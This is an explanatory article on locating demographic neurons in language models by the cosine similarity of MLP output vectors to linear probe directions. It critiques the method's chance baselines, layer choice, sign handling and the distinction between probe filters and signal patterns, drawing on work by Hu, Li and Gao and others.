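# Finding demographic neurons in language models by cosine similarity to a probe direction, and the limits of the method

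## Neurons, probe directions and cosine similarity

Demographic neurons are single units inside a language model that researchers associate with a social group, such as Black people, Latinos or women. Finding them is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. Researchers usually look for these neurons to study bias, because a language model can answer differently depending on a person's race or gender even when neither is relevant to the task. One way to find them is to train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which group a text is about, then search the model's weights for neurons whose output points the same way as the classifier's weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this method for toxic language in GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Hu, Li and Gao (2026)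 applied it to race and ethnicity in the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Tracing the Latent Threads*.

### What a neuron adds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token position, a transformer carries a vector up through the stack, 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, rather than overwriting it. The running vector is called the residual stream, a notion that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by its unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax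 function turns the scores into probabilities.

Every layer adds to the stream twice: once from attention, which moves information between positions, and once from the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer), which works on one position at a time. The neurons sit in the MLP layer, and its output is a plain sum over them:

MLP(x) = Σ a_j(x) · v_j

Here x is the residual stream at that position, after a rescaling step, and j runs over the neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Each neuron's output vector v_j has the same dimension as the residual stream and is fixed after training. The activation a_j(x) is a number that depends on the text and determines how much of v_j the neuron adds to the stream, and with which sign.

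### Why an activation can be negative

In older transformers, the layer computed a neuron's activation by taking the dot product of x with the neuron's input vector and setting negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. The neuron therefore added either a positive multiple of its output vector or nothing.

Most recent open models compute it differently. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out layers in which each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector g_j and an "up" vector u_j, and multiplies the two results. He found that such layers predicted text slightly better than ReLU layers of the same size, and put the success down to "divine benevolence". The variant that Llama, Mistral and Qwen use is SwiGLU:

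a_j(x) = Swish(g_j · x) × (u_j · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

(Hu and colleagues print "SwiGLU" in the place where Shazeer has Swish. SwiGLU is the name of the whole product.)

Like ReLU, Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, and it squashes negative ones to between 0 and about −0.28. The up product can take any value. If the gate product is 3, Swish gives about 2.86. An up product of 2 then gives an activation of about 5.7, while an up product of −2 gives about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. A negative gate product can also flip the sign, but only weakly. For example, a gate product of −1 and an up product of 2 give an activation of about −0.5.

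Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" precisely when its activation is negative, in contexts where a time expression is due. They also point out that reversing the signs of both u_j and v_j leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Two models could therefore compute the same function even though a given output vector points toward some direction in one model and away from it in the other. The sign of an output vector is meaningful only together with the sign of the activation.

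According to *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), many neuron studies looked mainly at large positive activations, a habit left over from ReLU. The paper zeroed only the negative inputs to the smooth activation function (GELU or a relative of Swish) in a small set of neurons, and the models' grammar got sharply worse. Doing the same to many more neurons outside that set left grammar largely intact. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) keeps only the sign of each neuron's activation. For at least 165 of 175 concepts, patterns of signs picked out the concept better than chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign, with opposite output vectors.

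### Probes, and what their success proves

A linear probe is a small classifier whose input is the model's internal state. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the residual stream at some layer, often averaged over all token positions to give a single vector h, and fits one weight vector w_c and one constant b_c per class. The probe's score for class c is

s_c = w_c · h + b_c

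and a softmax over the scores gives the predicted probabilities. The model itself does not change. Lee and colleagues trained a probe of this sort on 561,808 internet comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, holding back a tenth of them for validation. It classified 94% of the held-back comments correctly.

The weight vector w_c is the probe direction. Moving h along it raises the score for class c more than moving h the same distance in any other direction. With several classes, the direction's meaning is relative, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. In a probe for four ethnic groups, the "Asian" direction captures what distinguishes texts about Asian people from texts about the other three groups, which may not be what distinguishes them from text in general.

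A good probe shows that the stream contains information about the label and that a weighted sum can read it out, but not that the model uses that information. The probe can learn from anything that correlates with the label, and texts about different groups also differ in topic, place names and style. Some of what the probe picks up may have no effect on what the model does next.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar problem with single neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they chose a neuron to detect the phrase and measured how well its activations distinguished text with the phrase from text without it. The mean AUC was 0.988. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases. For the units of a transcoder, a separately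 trained replacement for the MLP layer with far more and sparser units, the figure was 75.6%. The neurons detected the phrases well in the test without representing them in any ordinary sense. A high probe score can therefore mean very little, although this evidence is about what a unit represents, which is a somewhat different question from what the model uses.

To test whether a model uses a direction, one has to change something and watch the output. Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe direction from the last layer while GPT-2 was generating text, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, with only a small loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. But changing the residual stream that close to the output alters the word scores more or less directly, so the drop doesn't show that the unmodified model relied on the direction.

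### Cosine similarity

To compare a neuron's output vector with a probe direction, the method takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, and the denominator divides out both lengths. The result ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), and is 0 when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). Take w = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2). The dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, both vectors have length 3, and the cosine is 8/9, about 0.89. If v were ten times as long, (20, 10, 20), the cosine would still be 0.89. If v pointed the other way, (−2, −1, −2), it would be −0.89. If v were (2, −2, 1), it would be 0. A neuron's alignment score is this cosine when v is the neuron's output vector and w is a probe direction.

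In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unlike in three, nearly all pairs of random vectors are close to orthogonal. Their cosines are centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 is about six standard deviations from 0. Trained weights are not random and tend to share some directions, so their cosines may well vary more, but one should still not expect a cosine near 0.89.

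Two neurons can have equally high cosine similarity to one probe direction and still be orthogonal to each other. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal but each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). They also warn against treating such similarities as a one-to-one measure of similarity in meaning, since they found nearly orthogonal vectors that stood for very similar concepts.

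### Reading a vector as tokens

To see what a direction in the residual stream might mean, researchers multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with the final residual stream, and list the tokens with the highest scores. This list is called the vector's token reading. An author writing as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 as the logit lens, to examine the residual stream partway through the model. The same calculation can be applied to output vectors and probe directions. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) note in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that the lowest scores are also informative, because they show which tokens the vector suppresses.

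The link to the model's predictions is easy to write down. Let e_t be the unembedding vector of token t. Adding a_j · v_j to the stream multiplies the probability of t, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, by

exp(a_j × (e_t · v_j))

If e_t · v_j is 0.5 and the activation is 2, the factor is about 2.7. If the activation is −2, the factor is about 0.37, so a token from the top of the list becomes less likely. The token reading depends only on e_t · v_j, which is fixed, so it cannot show how often the neuron activates or with which sign. The calculation also leaves out the final rescaling and everything that later layers do to the stream, so it is most believable near the end of the model.

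### Feed-forward layers as memories

The idea that a single neuron's output vector might mean something comes mostly from two papers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that each neuron works like an entry in a memory. The input vector is a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and the output vector is the value that the layer retrieves. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer ReLU model and had graduate students look at the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as text about television shows. The output vectors were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the output vector's top token matched the word that followed the text fragment that activated the neuron most in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% by chance. In the lower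 layers it almost never did, possibly because those layers encode information differently from the output.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) then claimed that output vectors often promote whole concepts, and the search for demographic neurons rests on this claim. One vector in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. Annotators looked at the top 30 tokens of 280 such vectors and assigned 55% of the tokens to some concept in one model and 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors the figures were 23% and 16%, so the effect is real, but people also find themes in noise. Both models predate gating. More recent work broadly supports the general picture. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye,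 Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained specifically to produce interpretable units, and found only a small gap in interpretability.

The 2020 annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A neuron that responds to, or writes, several unrelated things is polysemantic, and Avrahamy and colleagues consider this the usual case. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. As a result, a single neuron takes part in many features and a single feature draws on many neurons.

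### The method in outline

To apply the method, the researcher collects texts labelled by group, trains a linear probe on the model's residual stream, and takes the probe direction for each group. The researcher then ranks every neuron in the last few MLP layers by alignment score and takes the highest scorers as candidates. A person reviews the candidates' token readings and keeps the neurons whose tokens seem to fit the group. The ranking and the readings use only the weights and the trained probe, so they don't show what the neurons do on any text. To test this, the researcher runs the model on texts about different groups and checks whether the candidates' activations are higher for the group in question. Finally, the researcher alters those activations while the model is running, for instance by reversing their sign, and checks whether the model's answers change.

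## How neurons are ranked against a demographic probe

### The original search for toxic neurons

The search for demographic neurons follows a method that Lee and colleagues used for toxic language. Their probe was a single weight vector applied to GPT-2 medium's last-layer residual stream after averaging it over all token positions. They described the vector as an aggregate of every signal in the model that helps to classify a text as toxic. They ranked neurons by the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the probe, and kept the top 128 of the model's 98,304 neurons (24 layers of 4,096).

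The cutoff of 128 was arbitrary, and they report similar results with other cutoffs. They also stacked the 128 vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding a few directions that account for most of a set of vectors. One of these directions was associated with markedly gendered words, which they attribute to the dataset and the model. A probe for one label can therefore select vectors that are strongly related to another label.

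### Two datasets and five groups

*Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026), the revised version of *Tracing the Latent Threads*, replaced the toxicity probe with one that distinguishes several racial and ethnic groups at once. It used instruction-tuned versions of three models of similar size (Llama-3.1-8B from the United States, Mistral-7B from France and Qwen2.5-7B from China) to see whether models from different cultural settings encode race differently.

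Their first dataset, ToxiGen, is a large collection of machine-generated toxic statements about minority groups. The annotated part has about 9,900 statements about 13 groups. Hu and colleagues dropped four groups (women, LGBTQ people, people with mental disabilities and people with physical disabilities) and merged the other nine into five categories: Asian, Black, Latino, Native American and Middle Eastern. The Middle Eastern category combines statements about Middle Easterners, Muslims and Jews, so a probe can probably identify it largely from words about religion. There is no White category, so the "Black" direction is whatever separates statements about Black people from statements about the four other minority categories. The stereotypes also differ by group (one is that Asians are trying to take over the world with karate), so a probe could score well just by learning which stereotype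 goes with which group.

The second dataset, C-REACT, has 17,281 sentences from real clinical notes, labeled with the patient's race and ethnicity. Some sentences contain a direct cue, such as "AA female", where AA stands for African American. Others contain only an indirect cue, such as the patient's need for a Spanish interpreter or a recent move from France. C-REACT has five racial categories, but it includes no Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and only three Native American or Alaska Native patients. Hu and colleagues therefore kept only the other three categories: White, Black or African American, and Asian. They trained one probe on direct cues and another on indirect cues.

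The probes performed as follows on test data, with accuracy first and macro-F1 second:

| Model | ToxiGen, 5 groups | C-REACT direct, 3 groups | C-REACT indirect, 3 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9% / 0.74 | 90.4% / 0.79 | 81.6% / 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0% / 0.77 | 94.0% / 0.85 | 80.5% / 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.2% / 0.74 | 90.7% / 0.70 | 75.9% / 0.74 |

The F1 score for a group runs from 0 to 1. It falls when the probe misses texts about that group or wrongly assigns other texts to it. Macro-F1 is the average of the groups' F1 scores, with each group counting equally regardless of size.

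The ToxiGen probes beat the 20% accuracy expected from guessing among five equally common groups, so the final-layer stream clearly carries information about the group. The direct-cue probes look even better, but their macro-F1 is well below their accuracy, especially for Mistral. This gap is expected with a dataset as imbalanced as C-REACT, where a probe can get most sentences right and still do badly on a small group. The directions for small groups therefore deserve less trust than the others, and the paper doesn't report scores by group.

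The indirect-cue figures are uncertain because the test set probably had only 87 sentences; all three figures match whole numbers out of 87 (71, 70 and 66 correct). At that size the standard error is over four percentage points, so the gap between Qwen and Mistral could easily be due to chance. The "White" direction from these sentences is also strongly associated with Russia. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which Russian is the most frequent language among White patients. A probe trained on data from a hospital with many Italian patients would presumably have found a different "White" direction.

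### Whether a probe learns more than the group's name

If most training texts contain the word "Black" or "Asian", the probe may only be detecting the word. One way to check is to train a probe on texts that state the demographic and test it on texts that don't. Hu and colleagues trained separate probes for direct and indirect cues, but did not test probes trained on one type of cue on sentences with the other.

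Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, ran a test of this kind on Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which a user states their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each prompt also mentions someone else with different attributes, such as a rich neighbor, so that a probe can't succeed just by spotting the word "rich". They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages and added 500 ordinary questions that reveal nothing about the user. They trained a probe for each attribute at each layer, using the residual stream at the last token. At the best layer, the AUC was at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo.

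They next applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts in which the user gives only a name. They used the 50 most common first names for men and for women, and the 50 most common last names for Black and for White people, from US Census records. For Magistral, the gender probe separated male from female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and the race probe separated the last names with an AUC of 0.984. Results were similar for the other models.

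The probes also worked for occupations, though less consistently. When a user mentioned a job, the gender probe's score tracked the share of women in that job in US labor statistics, with rank correlations of 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. (A rank correlation of 1 means both measures put the jobs in the same order.) The class probe's score tracked wages well in GPT-OSS (0.70), but only loosely in Magistral (0.43) and Qwen (0.40). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the probes with a survey in which Americans placed foods, clothes, sports and other items on scales of gender, race and class. The GPT-OSS probes ordered about 80% of item pairs as the respondents did for gender and race, and 68% for class, compared with 50% expected by chance.

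These results are hard to explain if the probes learned only the words "woman" and "Black", since none of the test prompts contain them. The probes must have found a direction along which the models also place names and jobs. This direction probably comes from word statistics. In a sample of OLMo's training data, the share of women among people doing each job correlated with the model's gender score at about 0.8. The direction also affects the models' answers to at least some questions. Adding the race direction to the residual stream moved guesses about where the user's parents came from between Nigeria and France.

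It is less certain how much of this applies to the neuron search. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti probed for who is speaking, whereas Hu and colleagues probed for who a text is about. They also used the last token at the best layer instead of an average over tokens at the final layer, and their categories were binary. Most importantly, their evidence concerns directions in the residual stream. A direction can generalize well without any single neuron writing along it, because thousands of neurons can each contribute a little.

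### From a direction to a list of neurons

Before ranking neurons, Hu and colleagues looked at each probe direction's top tokens to check that the direction was related to its group. For most groups, it was. For two of Qwen's five ToxiGen directions, Black and Middle Eastern, the top 20 tokens include no recognizable group term, but Hu and colleagues still ranked neurons against both.

They ranked every neuron in the last four MLP layers by its alignment score with a group's direction and took the top 20. They then looked at each candidate's top 20 tokens and kept the neuron only if those tokens clearly fit the target group. Lee and colleagues had no such filter and kept all 128 of their vectors.

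The paper doesn't specify whether "top 20" means 20 neurons per group or 20 in all. Twenty per group is the more natural reading because the score uses one group's direction at a time, but the published lists fit both. For Qwen and direct cues, the list has 19 neurons: 4 for White, 7 for Asian and 8 for Black or African American. That means 19 of 60 candidates passed the filter if there were 20 per group, or 19 of 20 if there was a single pool. For Llama, the list has 8 neurons, so either 8 of 60 or 8 of 20 passed.

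The difference affects how much credit the ranking deserves. If 19 of the 20 best-aligned neurons had fitting tokens, cosine similarity alone would be a very good guide to such neurons. If only about a third did for Qwen and an eighth for Llama, much of the selection was done by the person reading the tokens. In either case, every neuron on the final list has fitting tokens because Hu and colleagues removed the ones that didn't. Such a list would look convincing even if the ranking were fairly poor, as long as a few suitable neurons made it into the pool. To judge the ranking, one would need to know how many neurons chosen another way, such as 20 random ones from the same layers, pass the same filter. The paper has no such comparison.

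The ranking also keeps only neurons with positive cosine similarity. In a gated model, a neuron with a strongly negative cosine can push the residual stream toward the group just as well when its activation is negative. Ranking by absolute value would include such neurons, but the token filter would then need to use their lowest-scoring tokens.

### What chance alone would produce

Ranking neurons by cosine similarity produces a top 20 for any direction, even a meaningless one. Judging a ranking therefore requires knowing how high the cosines would be for a direction unrelated to the neurons.

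For vectors that point in random directions, this is easy to work out, because the cosines follow almost exactly a normal distribution. Its standard deviation in Llama-3.1-8B is 1/64, as in the previous section. The last four layers have 4 × 14,336 = 57,344 neurons. The top 20 are 0.035% of these, and 0.035% of a normal distribution lies more than 3.39 standard deviations above the mean. The twentieth-highest cosine should therefore be about

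3.39 / 64 ≈ 0.053

The highest of 57,344 random draws is on average about 4.27 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a cosine of 0.067. The same calculation for the other searches gives:

| Search | Neurons | Standard deviation | Lowest cosine kept | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, last 4 layers, top 20 | 57,344 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, last 4 layers, top 20 | 75,776 | 0.017 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
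| GPT-2 medium, all 24 layers, top 128 | 98,304 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.137 |

In Llama, a random direction produces about 20 neurons with a cosine of 0.053 or more, even though the p-value for one such neuron tested alone would be about 0.0003. The figures for GPT-2 are higher mostly because it has only 1,024 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.1 is much weaker evidence there than in Llama.

These numbers are probably too low for real models, because trained weights don't spread evenly over all dimensions. Suppose the output vectors and the probe directions all lay within the same 400 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation of a random cosine would then be 1/√400 = 0.05, and the twentieth-highest cosine would be about 0.17. That value would arise by chance, even though it is about eleven times the standard deviation for 4,096 dimensions. The number 400 is only illustrative, but the same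 effect occurs whenever vectors concentrate in some directions more than others.

A probe direction is likely to align somewhat with late MLP neurons even if the labels are nonsense. Gradient descent trains a linear probe by adding and subtracting multiples of the training hidden states, so if the weights start at zero, w_c is always a weighted sum of those states. The late MLP layers contribute to the same hidden states.

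Shuffling the group labels gives a better baseline than random directions. The researcher reassigns the labels among the texts at random, retrains the probe, ranks the neurons and records the twentieth-highest cosine. A hundred repetitions show what cosines the procedure yields when the labels carry no information but the texts and the model are the same. Random directions take less compute and are still useful, especially if they are drawn with the same spread along each dimension as the real hidden states. Ideally, the person who reads the tokens would get the neurons from the real and shuffled rankings mixed together, without knowing which ranking each came from.

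Hu and colleagues report neither baseline and don't give the cosines, so a reader can't tell whether the twentieth neuron scored 0.06 or 0.4. Lee and colleagues give no cosines or baseline where they describe their extraction. Their finding that the cutoff hardly matters shows that the results don't depend on the number 128, but it doesn't show that the alignment exceeds chance.

The published lists contain some indirect evidence that the alignment isn't random. Hu and colleagues ran their search three times per model, with probes trained on ToxiGen, on direct cues and on indirect cues, and many of the same neurons turned up each time. In Mistral, all three neurons found with ToxiGen for Black people are also on the direct-cue list. In Llama, one neuron for Asian people and two for Black people are on all three lists. The top-20 lists for two unrelated random directions would have an average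 of 20 × 20 / 57,344 ≈ 0.007 neurons in common, so even one shared neuron would be surprising. The overlap is stronger evidence because machine-generated toxic statements and hospital notes have little in common apart from the groups themselves.

Another possible explanation, less favorable to the method, is that some neurons have a high cosine with nearly any probe direction trained on a given model's final states. They would appear in nearly every ranking, including those for the wrong groups. The token filter would hide this, because it removes a neuron about China from the candidates for Black people but keeps it among the candidates for Asian people. The full lists before filtering would show which explanation is right.

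### Why only the last four layers

It makes sense to restrict the search to late layers because the probe direction comes from the final layer. A neuron in one of the last four layers adds its output vector to a residual stream that only a few more steps will change. A neuron in layer 10 of Llama writes to a stream that 22 more layers will process, so its cosine with a final-layer direction is a poor guide to its effect there. Token readings, which Hu and colleagues used to filter the candidates, are also most believable near the end of the model.

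Searching all 458,752 neurons in Llama would raise the chance level for the twentieth-highest cosine only from 0.053 to about 0.061, so keeping the number of candidates down is a weak reason to limit the search.

Restricting the search to the last four layers leaves out seven eighths of Llama's neurons, including any that first detect that a text is about a certain group. A model that infers a patient's race from the mention of an interpreter has to connect the two somewhere, and that could happen in an earlier layer. The final-layer stream mostly serves to predict the next token. A probe trained on it may therefore pick up the probability the model assigns to words like "Asian" coming next, and the late neurons that align with the probe may be the ones that make such words more likely, which is a narrower role than representing the group.

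Results from wider searches suggest that the omission is serious. Lee and colleagues searched all 24 layers of GPT-2 medium with a probe from the last one, and the seven neurons they print as top examples are in layers 12 to 19. A search of the last four layers would have missed every one of them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes at every layer and got the best results at layer 20 of 40 in Magistral, 33 of 40 in Qwen3 and 13 of 16 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS it was layer 13, out of either 24 or 28, since the paper gives both totals. None of these is among the last three layers, and in Magistral the best layer is right in the middle. (The best layer for a probe needn't be the one where the relevant neurons are, since the stream carries information forward from earlier layers.)

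Looking at only a few layers may still be sensible if they are the right ones. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Bashir et al., 2025) found that the computations behind biased outputs are often concentrated in a small subset of layers. It also found that the components involved change after fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to bias, so one would have to find the right layers again for each model.

Researchers could instead train a separate probe at each layer and compare that layer's neurons with it. The output vectors and the probe direction would then belong to the same stage of processing, and a search could cover the whole model. But token readings of early neurons are often unintelligible, so researchers would have to judge these neurons by the texts that activate them, which takes far more work than reading a list of 20 tokens.

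## Why alignment with a probe is not contribution to the group signal

A neuron's cosine with a probe direction can be far above chance even if the neuron does nothing to separate the groups. The cosine is computed entirely from fixed weights, so it doesn't show whether the neuron's activation differs between texts about one group and texts about another. Without that difference, the neuron can't help tell them apart.

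### What a neuron contributes

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split a probe's score into one part per neuron. Take two groups, A and B, and let w be the difference between their probe directions, w_A − w_B. The larger w · h is, the more the probe favors A over B. For the final stream h, the sum is

w · h = Σ a_j × (w · v_j) + the parts from the embedding and from attention

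where j runs over all neurons in the model and a_j is the neuron's average activation over the token positions. Now average this over the texts about A, do the same for B, and subtract. The output vectors are the same for every text, so only the activations can differ, and neuron j accounts for

contribution of j = (mean a_j on A − mean a_j on B) × ‖v_j‖ × ‖w‖ × cos(w, v_j)

The length of w is the same for every neuron, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The alignment score uses only the cosine and leaves out the activation difference and the length of the output vector.

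Suppose all the vectors have length 1. A neuron with a cosine of 0.30 and an activation difference of 0.01 contributes 0.003. A neuron with a cosine of 0.03 and an activation difference of 1.0 contributes 0.03, ten times as much. The second neuron would almost certainly not make the top 20 in Llama, because its cosine is below the chance level for that list.

There are also far more weakly aligned neurons than strongly aligned ones. In an invented example, 20 neurons in Llama's last four layers each have a cosine of 0.1 with the probe direction, and the other 57,324 point in random directions, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.0125. Every neuron's activation differs by 0.1 between the groups, and the difference has the sign that helps the probe for all 20 aligned neurons and for 55% of the others. The aligned neurons then contribute 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 in total, and the others contribute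 a net of about 7. A slight majority among thousands of weakly aligned neurons can therefore outweigh a few well-aligned ones.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used nearly the same formula to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, rather than across two groups of texts, and projected the change in its output onto a toxicity probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, 239,460 neurons, slightly more than half, moved the stream away from toxicity. Sorting these by the sign of their alignment and the sign of their activation gave four almost equal groups (24.4% to 25.5% each), so a search for positively aligned neurons would have missed about half of them. The 256 best-aligned neurons, tested alone, explained only a small part of the drop in toxicity.

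The formula counts only what a neuron writes directly into the final stream, not its effects through later layers. A neuron with a large contribution may also be repeating information that is already there. In *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) found MLP neurons in GPT-2 and GPT-J whose output vectors line up closely with input vectors in the same layer, and concluded that some neurons preserve or erase existing information rather than compute anything new. A neuron could therefore align well with the "Asian" direction, and be more active on texts about Asian people, because it amplifies a signal that an earlier layer wrote.

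### A probe's weights are a filter

The direction that best separates two groups need not be the direction along which they differ. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this for classifiers that read brain recordings, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call a classifier's weights a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, and they call the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. A filter must both pick up the signal and cancel noise, so some of its weights may only cancel noise.

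Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and every text produced

x = s · (1, 0) + n · (1, 1)

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, s + n and n, where s depends on the group and n is noise unrelated to the group, such as the length of the text. The best probe is (1, −1), because it subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers s exactly. But the group signal lies along (1, 0). The second coordinate contains nothing about the group, and the probe gives it a weight of −1 only to remove the noise.

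The signal's own vector, (1, 0), and the vector (0, −1) both have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with this probe. A neuron that writes (0, −1) with the same activation on every text contributes nothing to the group signal, but it gets the same alignment score as a neuron that writes the signal. If the noise lay along (3, 1) instead, the best probe would be (1, −3), and the constant neuron would score higher, with a cosine of 0.95 compared with 0.32 for the neuron that writes the signal.

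Haufe and colleagues also measured the problem in simulated 64-channel recordings, where they knew the true pattern. They mixed 10% signal with 60% distractor and 30% random noise, then trained logistic regression classifiers. Over 100 datasets, the correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty on the weights, 0.65 with a penalty that favors sparse weights, and 0.76 with a penalty on the squared weights. All the classifiers put large weights on a corner of the channel grid that contained the distractor but no signal.

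Those misplaced weights were very stable across simulated datasets, so noise cancelling could also explain some of the overlap between Hu and colleagues' neuron lists. If toxic statements and hospital notes share some of the noise that a probe has to cancel, both searches could find the same noise-cancelling neurons.

The filter and the pattern coincide if the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real brain data are rarely uncorrelated, and the dimensions of the residual stream probably aren't either, since thousands of neurons add overlapping vectors to it.

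Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the difference matters in language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, they built a series of directions ranging from a classifier direction that accounts for variation within each class to the plain difference between the class means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for probing had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

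They then steered the models by adding each direction to the stream, at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best probing direction shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and directions between them worked better than either, although this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the probing and steering texts matched. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was.

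This is good evidence that the best probe and the most effective direction can differ in real models. However, Sadeghi and Becker used the last token at a layer slightly below the middle, not an average over tokens at the final layer. We don't know how far apart the filter and pattern are for a race probe, but this is easy to check by taking the cosine between the probe direction and the difference of means.

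### One group against the others

A probe for several groups has a further problem. Its weight matrix has one column, w_c, for each group, and adding the same vector u to every column changes every group's score by the same amount, u · h. Because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, the predicted probabilities stay the same for every text, but the alignment scores change.

With two groups, let w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (−1, 0). A neuron that writes (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with w_A, and one that writes (0, 1) has a cosine of 0. Adding u = (0, 3) to both columns gives (1, 3) and (−1, 3) without changing the probe's predictions. The first neuron's cosine with w_A falls to 0.32, and the second's rises to 0.95. The second neuron now also has a cosine of 0.95 with w_B, so it would rank first for both groups.

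The details of training determine which version of the columns the probe learns, because every version gives the same training accuracy. A penalty on the squared weights favors columns that sum to zero, because subtracting their average from each column minimizes the penalty. Without a penalty, plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the columns, because the predicted probabilities and the correct labels both sum to one for each text, so the updates to the columns cancel. If the weights start at zero, the columns still sum to zero after training, but if they start at random values, the columns keep their initial random sum. Hu and colleagues specify neither a penalty nor the starting values.

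When the columns do sum to zero, w_c is the average of the differences w_c − w_k over all groups k in the dataset, including c. It therefore represents group c against the others in the dataset, and adding or removing a group changes it. The "Black" directions from C-REACT and ToxiGen have different comparison groups, so a neuron could reasonably rank high for one and low for the other. The contribution formula uses the pairwise difference w_A − w_B because u cancels, which avoids the softmax problem.

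### Scaling and the final normalization

Researchers often standardize a probe's inputs, dividing each dimension by its standard deviation so that all dimensions vary equally. The learned weights then apply to the rescaled stream, but a neuron's output vector is still on the original scale. Each weight must be divided by the same standard deviation before the two can be compared. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 10 and the probe learns (1, 1). On the original scale, its direction is (1, 0.1). A neuron that writes (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1) but only 0.10 with (1, 0.1).

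Leaving the stream unscaled also has a drawback, because the same penalty then affects models very differently. In Sadeghi and Becker's series of directions, a stronger penalty moves the result from the filter toward the difference of means. The penalty's effect depends on the stream's variance, which within a class averaged about 0.01 per dimension in Llama but 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A penalty of 1 is therefore about a hundred times the average variance in Llama and a tiny fraction of it in Gemma. Using the same penalty for both could mean comparing something close to a pattern in Llama with something close to a filter in Gemma.

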